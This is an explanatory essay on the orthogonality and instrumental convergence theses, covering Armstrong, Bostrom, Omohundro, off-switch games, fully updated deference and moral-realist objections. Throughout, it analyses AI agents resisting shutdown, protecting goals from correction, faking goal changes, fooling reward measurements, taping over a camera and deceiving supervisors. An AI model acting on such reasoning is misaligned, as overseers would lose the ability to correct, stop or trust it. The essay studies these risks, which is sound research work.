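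Armstrong started with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that gets as much of a reward signal as possible, whatever the signal measures. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows that intelligence can serve any measurable goal, given unlimited computing power. To extend the argument to the real world, Armstrong imagined giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue some goal G. If the design works, an intelligent machine with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies this has to claim that a designer of unlimited intelligence would fail, that a human society would fail even if it had a million years and badly wanted to succeed, and that no course of training or evolution could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong found these claims extraordinarily strong.

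The second step concerned machines of roughly human ability that people could build. If a machine has a separate utility function, programmers can replace that function. For other designs, Armstrong began with the range of human motives, which includes those of saints, serial killers and conceptual artists. If people can build human-level AI, he argued, they can probably give it any goal that some human has had.

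He then looked for ways to extend that range. A person with a gun to their head may put great skill into a task they care nothing about, and the gun doesn't make them less intelligent. A programmer could build the same arrangement into one machine, with a capable planner whose goal is to survive and a simple program that measures progress towards G and punishes the planner if there is too little. G could then be anything the program can measure. But the planner could avoid punishment just as well by fooling the program, so the machine pursues G only as far as the measurement is accurate. Developers face the same problem when they train a model on a proxy.

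Armstrong thought the last step, to superhuman machines, was the most open to attack. People would reach superintelligence through a particular process, such as repeated self-improvement, which might not be able to produce every goal. He distinguished a modest objection, that large categories of goals would be out of reach, from a bolder one, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a few goals. Against the bolder one, he pointed out that designers who wanted a different goal would have to fail every time, even if they knew about the convergence in advance and did everything they could to prevent it. He also asked why failed attempts would all lead to the same few goals when accidents could just as easily produce a wider variety. He admitted that his reasoning worked less well against the modest objection.

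His most interesting argument involved an "oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If someone connected an oracle to a human-level AI that has goal G, the AI could ask what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that best achieves G. The pair would then pursue G with superhuman skill. Anyone who rejects the thesis for superhuman machines must therefore deny that people could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence needs to predict the consequences of its own actions. The argument assumes that the oracle will answer honestly whatever the question is for. An oracle with moral views might refuse to help or give misleading answers. Armstrong accepted a similar limit on another proposal, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, because this fails if the superintelligence can trick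 any committee.

For machines that people could build, he claimed only a weaker version of the thesis, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals.

### The payment argument

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that pursues paperclips is possible, but it might be very hard to make, or might need some mental defect to keep it from noticing that its goal is pointless. In the strong form, the agent needn't be complicated, inefficient or twisted, and wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to make them.

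Yudkowsky supports the strong form with a thought experiment in which aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip that people make. Nobody would find this intellectually confusing. People would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for plans that produce many. They would also remember to eat, since starving workers make few paperclips. As with the person who sells titanium cubes, a mind with ordinary human motives can do all the reasoning that the agent needs.

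Let U(π) be the number of paperclips that plan π would produce, p the payment for each one, and c(π) the dollar value the worker puts on the plan's harm to everything else they care about. The worker looks for the plan with the highest p × U(π) − c(π), and the agent looks for the plan with the highest U(π). Both have to estimate U and search through the possible plans. Suppose a clean plan makes 1,000 paperclips, and a dirty plan makes 5,000 but poisons a river, a harm the worker values at $10,000. The worker chooses the clean plan if the payment is below $2.50 per paperclip and the dirty plan if it is above. The agent chooses the dirty plan whatever the payment. The worker can always see that the dirty plan makes more paperclips, so a conscience changes the worker's choice without reducing their skill.

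Some goals are hard for any agent. People couldn't put a number of apples on a table that was both even and odd, however much they were paid, and the strong form doesn't imply that an agent who wanted to do this would do any better. The strong form also doesn't imply that every kind of machine can have every goal. Yudkowsky mentions AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing power. It can pursue only goals defined by its own sense data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it care about diamonds in the outside world.

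The strong form would be false if agents that wanted paperclips had to be less intelligent than agents paid to make them, for example because they needed a blind spot about their own goals. It would also be false if agents found it especially hard to keep pursuing unkind goals, or to design successors that shared them. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that it fails in a different way, because only some goals are stable in powerful machines that reflect on themselves. Human-friendly goals might be among the unstable ones, which would be bad news.

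The payment argument assumes that the worker's skill can be separated from the rest of their mind. But people who are good at engineering usually became good at it partly through curiosity and the company of other people. Yudkowsky replies that an agent can do research without curiosity, as long as it understands that research will lead to more paperclips. That seems right for an agent already clever enough to understand this, but it is less obvious how an agent without curiosity would become that clever. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved intelligence can't be separated from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

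### How a harmless goal leads to harmful conduct

Bostrom's warning about the pi calculator builds on an argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) in *The Basic AI Drives*. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have several tendencies, which he called "drives", unless designers explicitly counteract them.

*AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Like the pi calculator, the robot would have reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, regardless of who got hurt. Improving its own software would help it in every future game. He said the robot would behave like a "human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

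Omohundro also argued that advanced systems would come to pursue clear goals. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up fuel without getting anywhere better. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, so he expected evolution and markets to remove the ones rivals had found, and self-improving machines to remove the rest. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent that never meets anyone clever enough to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them and saves the effort of removing them.

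Bostrom generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five instrumental goals that would help achieve many final goals in many situations: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own mind, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and most people have good reasons to file a tax return without having an urge to do it.

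Even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to seek resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking its count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has a reason to continue if it has nothing else to do and loses nothing by using more resources. However, an agent that can't expand easily, or whose rivals already own everything within reach, may do better with what it has. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy. Extra intelligence isn't always worth having either. For example, a sea squirt larva digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock.

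Greater ability can turn a weak instrumental reason into a decisive one. Suppose a chess robot expects to play 10,000 more games if it stays on, and trying to disable its off switch would take as long as playing 200 games. If the attempt has a 1% chance of working, the robot can expect to gain only 100 games from it, so it lets people switch it off. A more capable version with a 50% chance can expect to gain 5,000 games, so it makes the attempt. The two robots have the same goal, but their owners could not have learned from the weaker one's good behaviour how the stronger one would act.

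An actual chess program doesn't do any of this. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that such a program's goal is defined only over board positions, so actions in the outside world have no meaning for it, however much computing power it gets. That is true of programs that search only through chess moves, but Omohundro's robot has to be able to represent its own off switch and plan actions that affect it.

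*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the more general objection that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve a goal. Agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the others for one of them. Robbing a bank would help many people achieve something they want, but very few try it. The objection is strongest against predictions about agents with many goals, and weaker against an agent like Bostrom's pi calculator, which has only one.

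Attempts to calculate how strong the tendency is have given mixed results. The philosopher Gallow considered an agent with randomly chosen desires. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that he found a bias towards the agent keeping its desires and making choices that leave more options open later. But he did not find that the agent was more likely than not to choose what promoted its own survival. The agent's particular desires can outweigh the biases he did find.

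### From possible agents to actual ones

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains how the two theses fit together. A very capable AI might have any of a huge range of final goals, and agents with most of those goals might tend to seek power. If so, before releasing such an AI, nobody should be extremely confident that it won't seek power. This is a good reason for caution, but it is a much weaker claim than a prediction that the AI will seek power. That prediction would need some account of which goals developers are likely to produce.

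Bostrom warns in a footnote that a possible agent may not be easy to build, even for someone who already knows how to build the intelligence. This applies to agents with goals that respect people as well as agents with arbitrary goals. The orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't make a paperclip maximiser likely or a benevolent machine unlikely. Yudkowsky uses the thesis to support two conclusions, that people could build a nice AI and that an AI they got wrong would not decide to become nice by itself. The second conclusion also depends on an argument about why agents protect their goals.

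Armstrong drew a similarly limited lesson for designers. A specific team will build the first advanced AIs with specific methods, and will probably aim at a narrow set of goals. For that team, the thesis implies only that intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they have to work on the goals directly. It is no reason to think that selecting more capable systems will make the goals worse.

Bostrom made one claim about likelihood in the same paper, that it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. This is plausible if programmers write the goal directly, since a few lines of code can define pi and nobody knows how to define welfare. The claim is harder to apply to a neural network, because training shapes its goals indirectly and developers have no reliable way to install either goal.

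## 2008 to 2025: why learning from mistakes does not repair a goal

An agent judges its results by its goal, so it can correct results that fall short of the goal without noticing that the goal itself is wrong. Developers who can't install the right goal directly therefore can't count on a capable system to fix a wrong one as it fixes its other mistakes. If someone sets a thermostat to 30 degrees by mistake, it will turn on the heating when the room is at 20 degrees. It has no second setting by which 30 degrees could be too hot.

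Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and rents a factory that it expects to make 100 an hour. The factory makes 80, which the agent notices only because it is counting paperclips, so it moves to another factory that makes 90. It now has more accurate beliefs about factories and a better plan, but it still wants as many paperclips as possible.

Then someone offers to replace the agent's final goal with making staples. The agent expects to make 1,000 more paperclips if it refuses and 10 if it accepts, so it refuses. It may correctly predict that it would be very good at making staples and would never want to change back, but neither would lead to more paperclips. Better predictions would only make the agent more certain that accepting would mean 990 fewer paperclips.

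### Why an agent would keep its final goals

Omohundro made this argument in his 2008 talk, using the example of an agent that loves books. If a software fault or a suggestion from an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future working against what it now wants. It therefore has a reason to guard its goals. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future. The argument doesn't cover instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent changes whenever it learns something relevant, as the paperclip maker did when it changed factories.

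Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might change its final goals on purpose:

- Others can see its goals and respond to them. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that adopts a goal of costly revenge so that nobody dares to harm it.
- Others care what its goals are, and it has a reason to please or frustrate them. If the person offering the staple goal also handed over 5,000 paperclips, the agent would accept.
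- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent that acts out of compassion.
- Part of its goal takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never affect a decision, so the agent deletes that part to save space.

None of these cases leads reliably from a bad goal to a good one. The agent that wants to become compassionate already has something good among its goals. In the other cases, the agent changes its goal only when doing so serves its current goal. People could reward an agent for adopting better goals, but if it could collect the 5,000 paperclips by pretending to change, pretending would serve its current goal better than changing.

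People do seem to let their final goals change. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. This person may already have wanted to become someone who cares about another person in that way. Bostrom also suggests that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, so some apparent changes are discoveries of goals they already had. Both explanations are compatible with his argument, but they show that human goals are less simple and clear than the goal of maximizing the number of paperclips.

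The argument also depends on how an agent evaluates its future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for legal moves and for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns the maximum score. If the agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then, typing the command is better than any chess move. If it uses its present utility function and foresees that the change would make it stop trying to win, it does not type the command.

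Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent both foresees the effects of a change and judges them by its present utility function. "Harmless" here means that the agent goes on pursuing the goal it started with, so an agent that started with a bad goal would keep it. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had also concluded that an agent wouldn't choose to change its utility function.

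In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she leaves the wall unfinished, but she no longer wants it blue, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

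In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one participant replies that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one without pressing the button. This seems right if her goal that day is for the wall to end up blue. An agent that cares only about satisfying whatever goal it has at the time could give up its goals, but another participant points out that such an agent would want to switch at once to a very easy goal, which needn't be a good one. In the same discussion, Southan accepts that AI systems might keep their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

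### Whether an AI would fix its own flaws

Current AI systems can't rewrite themselves at will, but later ones might. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a 2025 supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that such a system would fix whatever it regarded as a flaw. If it didn't care about human welfare, it probably wouldn't regard that as a flaw. It might even remove something people would want it to keep. For example, an AI with something like human curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation of what each piece of information is worth.

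Yudkowsky and Soares compare this AI to a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined. The killer won't necessarily become kinder and may well become more dangerous. The comparison works as a counterexample, because a single killer who learns to plan better and goes on killing is enough to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness.

Serial killers are weak evidence about how often intelligence and kindness go together, because they are a tiny group who stand out for their cruelty. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some people become kinder as they reflect, and that this is arguably more common among the wiser and more intelligent. They attribute this to a conflict many people feel between spite and a wish for harmony, which wiser people tend to settle in favour of harmony. An AI might instead have to settle a conflict between a tendency to feed users' delusions and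 a tendency to make things up, using other tendencies that might be just as strange.

That explanation assumes that AI systems lack human motives by default. This is plausible for a planner with a hand-written scoring rule. It is less obvious for a language model, which has learned to imitate a vast amount of human writing and might have acquired something that works like a wish for harmony. The comparison with serial killers can't settle this, because the answer depends on what training does to a network. The comparison does support the claim that reflection starts from the motives an agent already has, so its outcome depends on them.

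### What a trainer can correct

A trainer can judge an AI by a standard other than the AI's own goal, and can change the AI even if it would object, but can correct only the errors that show up in its behaviour. Suppose a trainer rewards a cleaning robot whenever a camera shows a clean floor, and the robot can't reach the camera. A robot that wants clean floors will vacuum, and so will one that wants pictures of clean floors. Both get the same reward, so a thousand more hours of practice would make the robot better at vacuuming without favouring either goal.

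The difference appears when the robot moves to a house where it can reach the camera. A robot that wants clean pictures can then tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. A trainer who looks only at the picture will reward the trick. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that trainers who see only part of what a model does can reward work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

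A trainer who finds the photograph can penalise the robot for it. The penalty might teach the robot to care about the floor, or it might only teach the robot to leave the camera alone when someone is likely to check.

### The off-switch game

The main reply to this argument accepts that experience corrects only beliefs, and proposes giving an agent beliefs about what people want. The agent's final goal would be to do what a person wants, without knowing exactly what that is. If the person reached for the off switch, the agent could treat this as evidence that it was about to do something the person didn't want. It would then change its behaviour while keeping the same final goal.

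Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked this out in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) for a robot with three options. It can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. Switching off is worth 0, so a rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative.

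The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of its best alternative:

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)} ≥ 0

The first term in the brackets is how much better it is for the robot to wait than to switch itself off, and the second is how much better it is to wait than to act immediately. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by leaving the switch alone. If it thinks U could be either positive or negative, it strictly gains.

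Suppose a household robot is considering a non-refundable holiday booking for its owner. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner would value the trip at 10 and a 20% chance that the owner would value it at −20. Booking immediately has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot asks first, the owner will approve the trip if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so asking has an expected value of 8. The two terms in the formula are therefore 8 and 4, and the incentive to wait is 8 − 4 = 4.

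This works only because the owner's decision depends on whether the trip is good. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off whether the trip was good or bad, waiting would be worth only half of 4, and the robot would do better to protect itself and make the booking. The same would be true if the owner decided by tossing a coin.

Real owners are somewhere in between. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, and the robot should ask as long as e is below one third. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the owner would like the trip, booking immediately is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so the robot should book without asking if the owner makes mistakes more than about 2% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, any chance that the owner will make a mistake is a reason not to ask.

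Sometimes that is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. But a robot that is confident and wrong would treat adults the same way. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached a similar result with machine learning models that estimate a person's tastes from choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The person in their model sometimes picks the worse of two nearly equal options. They found that the AI leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

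A robot with no idea what its owner wants can't pick out anything worth proposing, so designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that a robot is most useful when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped this assumption in an example about deleting files. A person has either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. An AI has a piece of code that suits one version or the other, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these values:

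| Person's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 7/4. The best arrangement for both therefore has the AI sometimes bypassing the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares the person's goal exactly. This means that bypassing people is not proof of a bad goal, and that designers who want an AI always to accept shutdown may have to give up some of its usefulness.

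### When the uncertainty runs out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection.

Suppose an AI thinks that people want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability, and scores outcomes from 0 to 1 by how well they satisfy the real preference. It expects a score of 0.5 if it makes half of each and 0.6 if it lets people switch it off and carry on without it, so shutting down is the better of the two. But if the AI can stay on, find out which they want, and make only that, it might score close to 1. A capable AI would foresee this and resist being switched off, even while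 it was still unsure what people wanted.

If the AI ends up with the right answer, its refusal may do people no harm. The danger is that the possibilities it considered never included what people really want. It would then learn everything it could, settle on paperclips or staples, and treat people's protests the way an AI with a fixed goal would.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, debated this with Yudkowsky in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out every better goal from the start. If they had left out the exact right goal but included one that gave people 99.9% of the possible value, people would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. He also pointed out that staying switched on to observe is an action, so unless the AI is sure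 this is harmless, it has a reason to ask permission for that too.

Yudkowsky replied that any rule people can currently state for learning human values would end up far from the truth. The AI would stop looking for evidence once more evidence wasn't worth gathering, and acting on its best guess at that point would destroy everything people care about. The two disagree mainly about whether an AI's picture of human wishes could end up wrong in a way that no further evidence would correct. Russell's reply works well against the paperclip example, in which the truth is ruled out from the start. But a guarantee of 99.9% of the value assumes that the remaining error has small effects, and Yudkowsky denies that designers know how to ensure this.

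An ordinary programming mistake can also make an AI go wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the person wants. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the software makes the AI calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both numbers are greater than 1, so nothing the faulty AI learns about the person's wishes would make it choose the safe action.

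In 5% of cases, the AI is faulty and the true value is −50, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person is better off without the AI. Telling it to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty AI still expects to gain by going ahead. It is uncertain about the person's wishes but treats the faulty part of its software as correct.

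Carey then considered an AI with a hard-wired rule that it must shut down on command. The person can now ask for the safe action and stop the AI if it does anything else. The result is 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average, even though the faulty AI still has the wrong goal. But if the AI can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, it will, and the average result is negative again. Designers could also promise the AI as much reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on, but in Carey's example, a faulty AI that could gain even slightly by avoiding the switch would still avoid it.

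## 2010 to 2026: objections that real intelligence would bring good values

Carey's faulty AI stays dangerous because nothing it learns changes what it wants. Some critics reply that such a machine wouldn't really be intelligent, because one clever enough to outwit humanity would also see that its goal was worthless. The dispute resembles an older one between Kant, who expected more rational beings to understand morality better and care about it more, and Hume, who didn't.

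### Moral truth

The most direct objection comes from moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. It has three premises:

- Truth: some goals are objectively more worth pursuing than others.
- Discovery: a sufficiently intelligent machine would find out which ones.
- Motivation: a machine that knew this would pursue the better goals.

If all three hold, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maker would give up paperclips for something better. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", because philosophers dispute every part of it.

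The truth premise alone doesn't conflict with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom framed to allow for moral facts.

The best argument that an intelligent machine would discover moral facts compares them with mathematical ones. Nobody can see or weigh a fact about prime numbers, yet a machine able to take over the world would surely know many of them. If general reasoning can reach mathematical truths, realists see no reason why it could not also reach moral ones. Evolution shaped human minds for survival and reproduction, but people have used them to question some of their own instincts.

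In mathematics, however, proofs can expose false beliefs. Someone who believes in a largest prime number contradicts other things they accept, and a good reasoner can find the contradiction. Parfit's man, who would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, has a preference that involves no such contradiction. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that "Tuesday" is only a calendar label. If his preference is irrational, as Parfit thought, it is unclear how more knowledge or better logic would correct it, since the fault lies in neither. A realist can answer that reasoning also reveals some truths directly. That may be right, but discovering those truths would then depend on a kind of insight that, as Bostrom noted, a superb planner might lack.

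The objection depends mostly on whether a machine that discovered moral truths would be motivated by them. Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go, and asks how it would respond to the claim that killing everyone has "negative utility". The machine can agree if this means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments many times over, or that it would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, but neither fact affects how many games it wins. Language models already discuss ethics fluently, which is some evidence that intelligent machines would discover moral truths, but not that they would be motivated by them.

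People often know what is right but fail to do it. Moral realists attribute this to weakness of will, and expect that a fully rational machine would be free of it and so do what is right. This assumes that being rational includes caring about what is right. A machine could carry out its plans without wavering even if they were all about playing Go.

Another version of the argument holds that a machine that felt pleasure would see directly from experience that pleasure is worth having, much as people do. But it would still need a reason to care about anyone else's pleasure. Parfit argued that the boundary between oneself and others matters less than people think, but his argument is controversial. The machine also might not feel anything at all.

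The reply to the realist also has a weakness. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maker couldn't recognise that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if a machine did so, its goal must have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, and the Tall Order would make some of them impossible.

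Even if the Tall Order is true, it might not save anyone. Suppose the correct morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are probably an inefficient way to do that, so a machine that followed this morality would rebuild them, along with everything else, into whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom discussed this possibility in 2014 and suggested a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way and the machine would use the other hundred billion or so galaxies to produce pleasure. A machine that accepted only the correct morality would have no reason to agree.

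The objection therefore needs a fourth premise, that the true morality protects people. If each of the four has an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Häggström doubts the Tall Order, and similarly treats it as a possibility that lowers the risk without removing it. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%.

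### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI risk changes the meaning of a word halfway through. They state the case like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
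3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. In the premise about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving a goal the agent already has. They cite a 2010 paper by Fox and Shulman, whose model of an ideal agent has no way to revise the reward it pursues. If the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

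They then try each meaning in both premises. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a machine with far greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. That casts doubt on the premise that its goal could be anything.

The other premise seems to fail if intelligence is only instrumental. The Go program AlphaGo plays better than any human, but like an ordinary chess program, it threatens nobody unless it can think about things beyond the board, such as its off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine that can widen its view like the general should also be able to consider whether winning at Go matters. They find it arbitrary that writers on AI risk allow an improved AlphaGo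 to think that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things are more important than winning.

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but expects it to judge any alternative by the goal it already has, as the paperclip maker did when it refused to switch to staples.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine could consider any claim that a person can, including the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it would reject that one because it is intelligent. For the same reason, it would reject the claim that some things are more important than winning at Go if "important" means "leads to more wins at Go".

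This makes the line much less arbitrary. The machine thinks about its off switch because the switch affects how many games it wins, and it would study ethics if that helped it predict a referee. It applies the same test to its own goal. Even the general in the comparison, who gives up the battle for the sake of the war, doesn't ask whether her country should be fighting at all.

Müller and Cannon consider whether relativism could save the argument for AI risk. On this view, no goal is better than any other, so even a general intelligence has no way to criticise its own goals. They object that a relativist can warn about human extinction only as a risk "in my ethics" and cannot discuss it with anyone who disagrees. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is highly sceptical of moral realism himself and still argues about ethics almost every day.

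The disagreement again depends on the Tall Order. If reflection gives a machine some standard beyond its present goals, and that standard motivates the machine, Müller and Cannon are right to expect it to revise a bad goal. Otherwise, reasoning more broadly only gives it more ways to achieve its existing goal. Müller and Cannon still expect that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

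### Changing a goal to gain trust

Häggström accepts that a machine would sometimes change its final goal under pressure from others. A year earlier, in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) had used such cases to object to the orthogonality thesis. Omohundro had already noted that an agent can gain by changing a goal that others can see. Miller and colleagues add that a more intelligent AI better understands when it can gain this way, so its goals will depend partly on its intelligence.

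In one of their examples, an AI will gain 10 paperclips if Alice helps it, and it promises her a reward that would use up 4 of them. The AI would have 6 paperclips if it kept the promise and 10 if it didn't, so it would break it. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, and the AI gets nothing. Now suppose the AI changes its code so that breaking a promise carries a penalty worth 5 paperclips, and shows Alice the new code. Breaking the promise is now worth only 5 to the AI, while keeping it is still worth 6. Alice can therefore trust the offer, so she helps, and the AI ends up with 6 paperclips instead of none. An AI that values only paperclips thus has a reason to make itself value keeping promises too.

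Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis should be split into a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that in any given environment, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. The weak form holds only that each combination can exist in some environment. (Yudkowsky uses the same two words differently, to separate the claim that such agents are possible from the claim that they are no harder to make.) Their examples count against the strong form but not the weak form.

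How much an AI's goals would change depends on its rivals. Miller and colleagues expect an AI that is by far the most powerful agent to keep its goal, since it needn't care how others treat it. An AI with a few powerful rivals would change its goal somewhat. If many equally advanced AIs competed for barely enough resources, each could gain an edge by giving a little more weight to winning over the others and a little less to paperclips. Any that didn't would die out, and unless the AIs agreed on a limit, the survivors would have given up almost everything they originally wanted.

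None of this favours honesty or kindness in general. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raid the fields if it can't tell. An AI that can't lie will announce when its castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, it will lose 50 on average if it is known to be honest and 20 if it is known to be a liar, so it would do better to stay a liar.

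A later bargain can also undo a change of values made in an earlier one. In another of their stories, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker ally, and each comes to value both products equally. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the paperclip maker ends up hating paperclips. An AI that came to value people through a bargain could lose that value in the same way, unless it had protected itself against this in advance.

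*Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* argues more modestly that the essay's version of Hume's argument is strong for an agent's final goal but weak for how the agent pursues it. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips may well keep its word but, like Bostrom's pi calculator, only as long as cooperation serves its goal.

### Values that change with intelligence

Other critics argue that intelligence and values are less separable than the orthogonality thesis assumes. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor rejects both the "orthogonal" view, that an agent's final goal stays the same however much it learns, and the "diagonal" view, that all agents approach a single final goal as they become more intelligent. Taylor calls the relation "oblique", meaning that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without bringing all agents to the same ones.

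Taylor's clearest argument is that an agent's goals depend on what it thinks the world contains, and a more intelligent agent will revise its picture of the world. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants as many souls as possible to reach heaven and then learns that heaven doesn't exist. That discovery doesn't determine what it should want instead. A goal about paperclips is less of a problem, since a bent piece of wire still exists after an agent learns about atoms. But Taylor suspects that paperclips too would come to seem an unnatural thing to care about, and knows of no satisfactory way to translate old goals into new concepts.

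Another argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Suppose a trader thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely. Stocking umbrellas is worth 6 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't, and stocking sunglasses is worth 4 if it's sunny and nothing if it isn't. The expected values are 3 and 2, so the trader stocks umbrellas. A second trader thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine but values everything that happens in the rain half as much. For this trader the expected values are 2 and 4/3, which are in the same proportion, so both traders always make the same choice. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do as well. But the example shows only that an observer can't always tell beliefs and values apart. Taylor considers this argument weaker than some of the others.

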